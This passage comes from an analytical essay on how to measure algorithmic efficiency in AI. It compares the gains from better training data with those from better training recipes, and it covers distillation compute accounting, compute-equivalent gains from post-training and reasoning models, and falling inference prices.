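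In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe when both models are fairly similar Transformers. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, but he isn't sure this explanation works quantitatively, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

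Millidge would bet heavily that the gains come from the data, but he calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes." To test it, he proposes training an architecture from 2022 and one from 2025, each on data from 2022 and on data from 2025, with the same compute.

### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe here means the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to the much larger UltraFineWeb. UltraFineWeb's makers used a trained classifier to select pages likely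 to improve a model.

The experiment had four main steps:

1. Train combinations of recipe and text at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokenizer and passage length throughout.
2. At each budget, try several model sizes and keep the one with the best balance between parameters and tokens.
3. Score the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.
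4. Divide the compute of a reference combination by the least compute with which a newer one matches its score.

Patel and Han used benchmarks because loss on any fixed text would favour the models whose training data most resembled that text. Benchmarks are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han trained at least three copies of each model in the scaling curves to reduce the noise.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Factor per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
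|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Text | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The first two totals are for a budget of 10^19 FLOP, and the third is 1.57 to the sixth power. Millidge would have won his bet at this scale. The text gave more than three times the gain of the recipes.

Progress wasn't steady from year to year. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with questions in ordinary English. They also expect the Pile to overtake the small OpenWebText in larger runs. In this experiment, "better data" therefore means data that gives better results on these ten tests in training runs of these sizes.

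### Why the two gains don't multiply to 44×

Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, about three times the joint gain of 15×. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to about 26× over six years, which is above the joint range's high end of about 20×.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe improvements in data and algorithms as mostly independent. They trained models on all 49 combinations of training recipe and text at 3.16×10^18 FLOP, and found that adding one effect for the recipe to one for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores. However, additive effects on test scores don't necessarily mean that the compute gains multiply.

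Suppose a model trained on the old text with the old recipe scores 20 at 10^17 FLOP, 30 at 10^18 and 36 at 10^19. Suppose also that new text adds 6 points at every budget, and a new recipe adds 3.

- With the new text, a run of 10^18 FLOP scores 36, which used to take 10^19. The gain is 10×.
- With the new recipe, a model scores 36 at the budget where the old combination scores 33, about 10^18.5 FLOP. The gain is 3.2×.
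- With both, a model scores 36 where the old combination scores 27, about 10^17.7 FLOP. The gain is 20×, although 10 × 3.2 is 32.

The points add up exactly, but the last few correspond to less compute because the old curve is steeper at small budgets. The gains would multiply only if every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points.

The real shortfall is larger than the one in the example, so some of the improvements probably overlap. The 88% is compatible with this. If the effects in points were proportional to the logarithms of the two gains, the recipes would explain only about 19% of the variation. The unexplained 12%, which is partly noise from training each combination once, could then include an overlap nearly as large as the recipes' own effect.

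Because the gains overlap, the credit for each change depends on which is made first. Changing the text first gives a 12× gain, and the new recipe then multiplies it by only 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7×, and the new text then multiplies that by 4. Averaging the two orders, as Ho and colleagues do in their Shapley analysis, credits about 7× to the text and 2.1× to the recipe, so the text accounts for about 70% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale.

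### Why 1.57× is so far below 3×

Patel and Han give several reasons why their yearly rate is about half the usual one. Their runs were too small to benefit from methods that help mainly at large scale or with long passages. They used the same tokenizer throughout and tuned mainly the learning rate. For each year they chose one training recipe and one dataset, which may not have been the best available. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they left out synthetic data, text written by experts and newly collected sources.

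They also mention savings in running a finished model, but these can't explain a gap between two rates for training compute. The different starting dates probably explain more of the gap, because Ho and colleagues' data include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while Patel and Han start after it.

The recipes may also matter in a way that efficiency gains don't measure. Patel and Han think work on models has been valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, so they warn against concluding that data engineering produced most of the progress in those years.

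The 12× data gain was measured at small scale and could be larger or smaller with more compute. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses roughly 6 billion tokens, so the small OpenWebText was still big enough. A run of 10^22 FLOP would use about 180 billion tokens and go through OpenWebText 20 times, so the advantage of a larger collection should grow with compute. But careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text without losing much.

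### Better text in larger models

The best evidence from larger runs comes from *DataComp-LM*, by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). They fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 2×10^19 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP, and changed only the text, which they drew from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. After 416 experiments, they settled on DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens.

The step that helped most was scoring each document with a simple classifier and keeping only the top 10%. When the classifier's examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the kept documents scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks. It scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles. Text that resembles good answers seems to be especially useful for tests made of questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge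 that their models are weaker at code and mathematics.

Leaked test questions are an unlikely cause of the gain, because the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% after the overlaps found with MMLU were removed from the training text. This check can't rule out a more general fit to that style of question.

Li and colleagues report two large savings. Their longest-trained model came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, and a shorter run beat Llama 2 7B on MMLU with 7 times less. Part of each saving comes from the balance between model size and amount of data, rather than from better data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. Beyond a certain point, further training lowers a small model's loss slowly. The DCLM model saw about 370 tokens per parameter. Under the simplified formula used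 earlier for the wrong balance between size and data, with the same exponent of 0.35, this difference accounts for a factor of about 2.5, which leaves roughly 2.6 for the text and everything else. The same correction reduces the 7× to about 4×. However, the shorter run scored lower than Llama 2 on the full set of 53 tasks (31.8 against 34.1).

A cleaner comparison uses models of the same size and recipe:

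| Text | Tokens | 22 tasks | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

The model trained on DCLM-Baseline beat the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset, on all three measures with half the compute. The gain from text alone was therefore more than 2× at about 10^22 FLOP, between two datasets of the same period. Patel and Han's largest compute budget was about a thousand times lower, so this result partly answers the objection that their models were too small. Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of ten datasets changed little with scale. Scores from their smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion parameters, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for 3-billion-parameter models.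 The size of the gain could still change with scale, even if the ranking stays the same.

### When filtering stops helping

Filtering discards text, so a developer with enough compute eventually runs out of filtered text and has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such repetition on models that learn from captioned images. In short runs, the strictest filter, which kept the best 10–20% of the data, gave the best results and the loosest gave the worst. With 20 times as much training, the order reversed.

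In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes for increasing lengths of time, repeating the text as needed. At small compute budgets, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions.

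Large models even learned something from scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order, in amounts that reached twice the size of the original sample or more. This made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but one with 330 million parameters ended up better than without the extra documents, probably because scrambled text still shows which words tend to appear together.

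To estimate when this would matter for real training, they repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the whole 240-trillion-token collection, which is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. At that scale, unfiltered text should beat RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs, which they cite as an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. The extrapolation covers only dense models trained without synthetic data.

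Strict filters should lose their advantage much sooner. At 5×10^26 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model would need about 40 trillion tokens, or nearly 11 passes through DCLM-Baseline. Earlier research that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes. Developers can loosen the filter or add other sources, but then they lose part of the gain measured at small scale.

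The gain from filtering thus shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1×, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. A data gain measured at 10^19 FLOP probably overstates the same filter's benefit to the largest models, and it doesn't measure the value of new text.

### Who pays for the teacher

Distillation and synthetic data make training compute harder to measure because both use a larger model, the teacher, to help train a smaller one, the student. Training compute normally includes only what was used to train the student. Epoch AI notes in an essay that leaving out the teacher's compute makes the student look very efficient, which then appears as software progress.

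DistilBERT is the usual example. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* that it is 40% smaller than BERT and runs 60% faster. The claim that it took only 3% of BERT's training compute is less secure. According to kikaben's summary of the paper, *DistilBERT*, training took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, compared with one day on 1,024 of them for RoBERTa. That is 720 chip-hours against 24,576, or 2.9%. So the 3% probably compares DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT that took more compute to train, rather than with the BERT model it was distilled from. DistilBERT also kept only 97% of BERT's performance, so even if the 3% were measured against BERT, the 33× reduction in compute would not be a gain at fixed performance.

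The general calculation needs four quantities. Let S be the compute for training the student, P the compute the teacher uses to make predictions for the student's text, T the compute for training the teacher, and R the compute that ordinary training would need to reach the student's performance. If n students share the teacher and its saved predictions, then:

gain = R / (S + (P + T)/n)

Suppose the teacher has 100 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so T is 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The student has 10 billion parameters and learns from 1 trillion tokens, so S is 6×10^22. The teacher's predictions on those 1 trillion tokens take about two operations per parameter per token, so P is 2×10^23, more than three times the student's training compute. Suppose also that R is 6×10^23.

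| What the count includes | Compute per student (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 6×10^22 | 10× |
| The student and the teacher's predictions | 2.6×10^23 | 2.3× |
| The student, the predictions and the teacher's training | 1.46×10^24 | 0.4× |
| The same, shared among 10 students | 2.0×10^23 | 3.0× |
| The same, shared among 100 students | 7.4×10^22 | 8.1× |

Training a teacher just for one student would waste compute, but with three or more students, distillation takes less compute than ordinary training. Synthetic text is much the same, except that P is the compute used to generate the text, including any text the developer discards. Saved text can be used to train many later models, so the compute per model can become very small.

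Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already exists, or many students will share it, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. In a summary of the results, Busbridge (2025) adds that distillation is more efficient only if the compute used to train the teacher doesn't matter, and that the benefit disappears with enough compute and data.

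The right row of the table depends on what the rate is for. A company that can use someone else's finished model doesn't have to spend the compute T, so the first two rows describe how much compute it needs to catch up. The third row applies to a developer that also has to build the teacher. If the developer would have trained the large model anyway to sell access to it, the only extra compute is again for the student and the predictions.

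### Which data effects the published rates miss or exaggerate

| Data effect | Rates that miss it | Rates that it makes too high |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection and cleaning of web text | ImageNet, retraining experiments, speedrun | Small-scale rates, if applied to the largest runs |
| Text on new subjects and skills | The same, and mostly rates based on loss | None, if the tests represent real use |
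| Text that imitates the tests | Rates based on loss | Rates based on benchmarks |
| Help from a larger model | Ho and colleagues' 3× (excludes distilled models) | Catch-up rates, if read as total cost |
| Work and compute spent on making data | Nearly all | Nearly all, if read as total cost |

Rates that fix the dataset understate the total efficiency gain because they leave out improvements in data. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text increased efficiency by 4× to 12× over six years, depending on whether the recipe changed first. Such rates therefore miss a gain of 1.26× to 1.51× a year, at least at small scale. The usual estimate of 3× a year already includes some of this gain, so combining it with the full amount would count part of the improvement twice.

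Loss-based rates leave out the gains from text that teaches new skills, as does Patel and Han's 12× figure. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this data coverage and distinguishes it from quantity, which means more of the same, and quality, which means better examples of skills already in the data. Developers have been paying experts for this kind of material, but nobody has published a controlled measurement of what it is worth in compute.

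Benchmark rates include the gains from the experts' material, but they can't separate those gains from the effect of training on material that resembles the tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts and internet spam. If so, the same change in training data is a huge gain on one measure and a loss on another. The gain can still be real, since hardly anyone needs a model that knows about spam, but only to the extent that the tests resemble the work people want done. That resemblance matters more for the benchmark rates of 6× to 60× a year than for the older estimate of 3×.

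## Counting gains made after pretraining

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year covers only pretraining. It leaves out instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and everything else developers do to improve a pretrained model, such as giving it a calculator or telling it to work step by step. On some tests, these changes raise scores as much as a pretraining run ten times larger would, often using less than 1% of the original training compute. They are probably the largest omission from the usual rate. They are also hard to add to it, because the rate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls, while post-training raises the score of an existing model.

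### Turning a higher score into compute

To put the two kinds of progress on one scale, researchers ask how much more pretraining would have raised the score by the same amount. Suppose a test score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and a new technique adds Δ points. Then:

gain = 10^(Δ/s)

Davidson and colleagues applied this approach to a method of training verifiers, which are models that rate other models' solutions to mathematics problems. The new method had people check every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and it raised the score by about 8 points. Under the old method, a larger model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. The gain is therefore equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

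Because Δ/s is an exponent, a small error in s can change the answer greatly. In another case, an agent called LATS scored 71 on a question-answering test where an earlier agent had scored 32. Davidson and colleagues had only two models from which to estimate s, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models scored 15 points apart, with an estimated tenfold difference in compute, so the estimated gain was 10^(39/15), or about 400×. If tenfold compute added 20 points, the gain would be 90×, and if it added 12 points, 1,800×. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the tenfold estimate is a further source of error.

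The formula also gives a large gain whenever extra pretraining compute barely raises the score. A technique that adds 5 points has a gain of 10× on a test where ten times the compute also adds 5 points, but 100× on a test where ten times the compute adds only 2.5 points.

### Five kinds of enhancement

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues covers techniques that researchers had mostly tried on models of GPT-3's generation. It sorts them into five classes: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that run a model in a loop or divide work among copies of it), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives examples from each class, with the one-time compute shown as a share of the original training compute and the compute per answer as a multiple of what the same model used before.

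| Class | Example | Gain | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which can use a calculator and a search engine | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, or reasoning step by step | over 9× on several tests | none | up to 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, on programming problems | over 10× | none | 80× |
| Choosing solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 attempts | over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
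| Data | Orca, fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | about 10× | 2.5% | 1× |
| Data | InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | over 3,900× on following instructions | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5×, and Epoch AI puts the usual range for a single technique at 5× to 30×. But the gains are often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer did no better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator, and InstructGPT showed little or no gain on many standard language tests.

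The figures are closer to minimum values for each technique's best case than to typical gains. Many are stated as minimums. For example, a gain of "over 9×" for chain of thought means that the technique improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. PaLM came in only three sizes, and 9× was the gap to the next one. The figures reflect the best case because, for each test, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the highest figure that any pair of models gave. The original papers may also have chosen tests that suited their techniques.

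The estimated gain from chain of thought depends heavily on which models are compared. The largest PaLM model had seen too little text for its size, so it was worse than a well-balanced model with the same compute, which made the technique look better. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models that were probably better balanced, the gain was only 1.2× to 2× on seven of eight tests, though those tests also involved less mathematics. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model without chain of thought did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless 0.05×, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

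The highest figures are the least trustworthy. Google's Minerva was a version of PaLM with further training on scientific text. Fitting a straight line to the PaLM models' scores on hard mathematics problems gives an estimated gain of 1,700× from that training, and 1.2 million× when Minerva also answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these results implausibly high and think the straight line is probably wrong. InstructGPT's estimated gain of 3,900× is based on human judges' preferences, which its developers had trained it to satisfy.

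These gains don't give a yearly rate, because each technique is a one-time gain and most overlap with earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues expect that combining several techniques on the same task would give much less than the product of their separate gains, but few studies had measured combinations. If a new technique arrived every two years and multiplied all earlier gains by 10, the rate would be about 3.2× a year. With one every five years, it would be about 1.6×.

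### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg converted the improvement into pretraining compute in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which appeared in 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. Plot the test scores of one developer's models against their pretraining compute and fit an S-shaped curve.
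2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide it by the ordinary model's compute.

On an S-shaped curve, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose an ordinary model scores 50%, which is a log-odds of zero, and tenfold compute adds 1.2. A reasoning model that scores 76% has a log-odds of 1.15, so its gain is equivalent to using 10^(1.15/1.2), or about 9×, as much compute. If it scored 90%, the gain would be 68×. Near the top of a test, a few more correct answers can greatly change the estimated gain.

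For o1, the method gives about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, and then for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. That estimate is larger than most estimates for the Transformer at a fixed scale, although the Transformer's gain applied to almost every use of language models.

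The pairings of models are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had improvements besides reasoning training. DeepSeek's models couldn't provide a cleaner comparison, partly because the ordinary model, V3, had already learned from an earlier reasoning model.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, making the estimated gain too small. The later GPT models on the fitted curve had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fit attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so a given rise in score translates into too small a gain. Ho and Berg also think reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of these early reasoning models. Counting an extra 20% would lower a gain of 9× to 7.5×.

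### How much of the gain is longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its extended thinking switched on or off, so Ho and Berg could compare the two modes. They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. For a total of 10×, an even split means each contributed about 3.2×, because the two factors multiply.

Even the 3.2× gain came with more computation at run time. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20. Part of the gain credited to training may therefore also come from longer answers.

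Reasoning also helped much more on some tasks than on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain at its longest thinking setting was four times as large on a mathematics competition test as on GPQA. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, but it raised scores on most of the others by more than 5 percentage points. GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative writing were among those that showed little or no benefit. OpenAI reportedly saw minimal improvement in personal writing and editing from an early version of o1.

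One explanation is that a computer can easily check answers in mathematics or programming, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. It found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, the WeirdML V2 data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

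Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning models also do better at AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Several of them beat GPT-4.5 there, despite its reputation for good writing. But most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the fact that reasoning helps on 90% of benchmarks doesn't mean it helps with 90% of people's work.

### An informal 3× a year

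The main yearly estimate for post-training comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. A footnote to the October 2024 version estimates how quickly effective compute grew between about 2018 and May 2024:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training) = 35× a year

The first two factors come from published work by Epoch AI. Anthropic calls the third an "informal estimate" and gives no data or derivation for it. The match with the usual 3× for pretraining is probably a coincidence and isn't evidence for either number.

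If post-training had contributed gains of 3× a year, the total would have been about 730× over the six years from early 2018 to early 2024. Given InstructGPT's results, that total is possible for following instructions, but it is hard to believe for the many language tests on which InstructGPT barely improved. A constant rate also describes those years poorly, because developers did much less post-training in 2018 than in 2024.

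Despite its weak basis, the number affected a threshold in the policy. The policy treated AI systems that could dramatically accelerate AI research as a danger sign, and defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. At 35× a year, that is 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×. Without the post-training factor, the same rule would give about 140×. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic counted post-training improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect.

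### Measuring reinforcement learning directly

Research from 2026 has started to measure how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact, though only on small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess as a test case. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, fine-tuned them on examples of working through possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each puzzle has one correct line of play, so every attempt is either right or wrong.

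Researchers ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, each taken from several points in its pretraining, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total is small, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

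Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute also added more to the score when the model had seen more games in pretraining. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. The compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on scale too, and a value measured on one model might not apply to a larger one.

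The measured gain depends just as much on how researchers score the models. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt. But when models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, the larger ones hardly improved and sometimes got slightly worse. Additional pretraining often helped more. The same reinforcement learning could therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain by the first measure and a gain of about 1× by the second.

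These results also weaken the assumption that post-training compute is too small to count. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's score as much as ten times the pretraining compute would. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, the saving is 9.9×. If it uses half as much, the saving is 6.7×, and if it uses the same amount, 5×. A full count includes the compute for generating the model's attempts and for judging them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026), which compares ways of using a fixed budget, counts judging explicitly because some systems use a second model to do it.

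Calculating a yearly rate of efficiency gains from reinforcement learning would require a reliable curve for comparing methods, as well as compute figures for many models, and neither exists yet. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on a formula for how performance grows with post-training or run-time compute, and Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too thin for a reliable trend.

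### When longer thinking uses up the saving

A developer can often replace training compute with run-time compute. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, is an extreme case in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. An AlphaCode model with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidate programs for each problem beat one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The smaller model took about 100 times less compute to train but used roughly 33 times as much on each problem, because it wrote 1,000 times as many programs and each took only about 31 times less compute to write.

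To find out when such a trade stops paying, let T be training compute and r the compute per answer. The saving disappears after this many answers:

answers = (T_plain − T_reasoning) / (r_reasoning − r_plain)

Suppose a reasoning model has 100 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 1.2×10^24 FLOP, and reasoning training added 20%, for a total of 1.44×10^24. Suppose also that an ordinary model needs ten times the pretraining compute, 1.2×10^25 FLOP, to match its scores. If developers scale up parameters and data by the same factor, the ordinary model has about 316 billion parameters.

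At two operations per parameter for each token, a 500-token answer from the ordinary model takes 3.2×10^14 FLOP. If the reasoning model writes 15 times as many tokens, each answer takes 1.5×10^15 FLOP. The reasoning model saves 1.06×10^25 FLOP in training but uses 1.2×10^15 more per answer, so the saving disappears after about 9 billion answers.

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Ordinary model's total compute divided by the reasoning model's |
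|---|---|
| None | 8.3× |
| 1 billion | 4.2× |
| 9 billion | 1× |
| 100 billion | 0.3× |

Nine billion answers is more than any research group will ever need, but it is not many for a popular product. Epoch AI estimated that close to a billion people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026. If a billion users each asked one question a day, they would use up the saving in nine days.

The result depends largely on the length of the answers. If the reasoning model used 60 times as many tokens as the ordinary model, the saving would disappear after 1.9 billion answers. If it used only three times as many, the saving would never disappear, because the model's smaller size would more than make up for its longer answers. Chips also tend to run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, so the saving would usually disappear sooner if measured in chip time.

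Ho and Berg point out that when a gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run may need more text than exists. In that case, the calculation compares the reasoning model with an ordinary model that nobody could train.

### The falling price of an answer

The cost of using a model is worth measuring separately, because training efficiency is a poor guide to it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) takes old token prices from archived web pages and multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used on a test, as recorded by Epoch AI. This gives the price of running the whole test. The data cover April 2024 to late 2025 and three tests: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a programming benchmark) and a mathematics competition test.

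They then fitted this formula to each test separately:

ln(price) = constant + b × (log-odds of the score) + m × (years)

The coefficient b accounts for better models being more expensive, and m measures how prices changed at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−m) each year. The main results use only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them. For these, the price fell about 5× a year on GPQA and 12× on the mathematics test. It fell 4.7× a year on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% interval, from 0.7× to 32×, includes the possibility of no fall.

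Lower prices can also come from smaller profit margins or better chips, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. To limit the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. To remove the effect of hardware, they divided the fall in price by the yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computation.

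| Models | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | Mathematics (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, open and closed | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9×) |
| Best open models | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3×) |
| Best open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |
| All open models, adjusted for hardware | 0.85× (0.4–1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6×) |

The third row is the basis for the claim that better algorithms make models about 3× more efficient to run each year. Both adjustments are rough. A closed model's price per token is the same for every question, so competition should lower prices by a similar factor on both tests. But restricting the data to open models changes the GPQA result by a factor of 1.15 and the mathematics result by a factor of 2.5. Some of that difference is probably due to noise or to closed models improving faster at mathematics.

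The hardware adjustment assumes that costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. But the title of the source cited for this figure describes a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of only 1.3. With 1.3, the results would be 3.5× and 3.6×. After either adjustment, the remaining gains also include those from software that keeps chips busier and from small models that learned from larger ones.

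The last row of the table shows that, for open models as a whole, the adjusted price of a given GPQA score didn't fall, and may have risen slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers were optimising many of these models for other things, such as speed. The 3× figure therefore applies to a customer who always switches to the best available offer.

The rate also depends on the level of performance. Before adjusting for hardware, prices fell 31× a year for models in the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7× a year for those in the lowest. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 3.1× gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware between 2023 and 2025, which is about 1.8× a year.

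The similarity to the usual training rate doesn't confirm that rate either. Under balanced scaling, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year, the model's size and cost per token should fall by only √3, or about 1.7×. For the cost per token to fall 3×, there would have to be other savings, such as from mixture-of-experts designs or from training small models for unusually long. Training a small model for longer makes its answers cheaper but uses more training compute, so the two series can even move in opposite directions.

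### Price per token and price per task

Earlier work by Cottier and others at Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by 10× to 1,000× a year depending on the level of performance. They measured the price of a token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of finishing a test and covered a later period and many more models.

The difference between price per token and price per question matters most for reasoning models. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per question, so each question costs 1 cent. A new model with the same score costs $1 per million tokens but uses 8,000 tokens per question. The price per token has fallen 10×, but the price per question has fallen only 1.25×, to 0.8 cents.

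The total cost of running a typical new model on GPQA or SWE-bench Verified stayed level or rose, because newer models are often larger and generate more reasoning tokens. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Customers have mostly used the efficiency gains to get better answers rather than to spend less.

### Abilities with no multiplier

Some post-training changes allow a model to do things that it couldn't do before at any size. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, GPT-4 planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. A bare language model can only produce text, so no amount of extra pretraining would let it operate the robot, and the compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain for many scaffolding techniques.

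*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and treats reinforcement learning, from both human feedback and checkable answers, as a change that efficiency can't really measure. That seems too strong as a general rule. On any test that a base model can attempt, a small model with this training may match a larger one without it, and the difference in compute is then a good measure of the gain. The gain is undefined only where the base model can't attempt the task or more pretraining doesn't help.

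It isn't always clear which of these cases applies. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If so, the base model would do as well given enough attempts and a way to pick out the right answer, and the gain is a reduction in run-time compute. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, this explanation fit the easy puzzles well. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led models to correct moves they had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves.

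A method can also raise the highest score that any amount of training would reach. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses a formula that separates this effect from efficiency:

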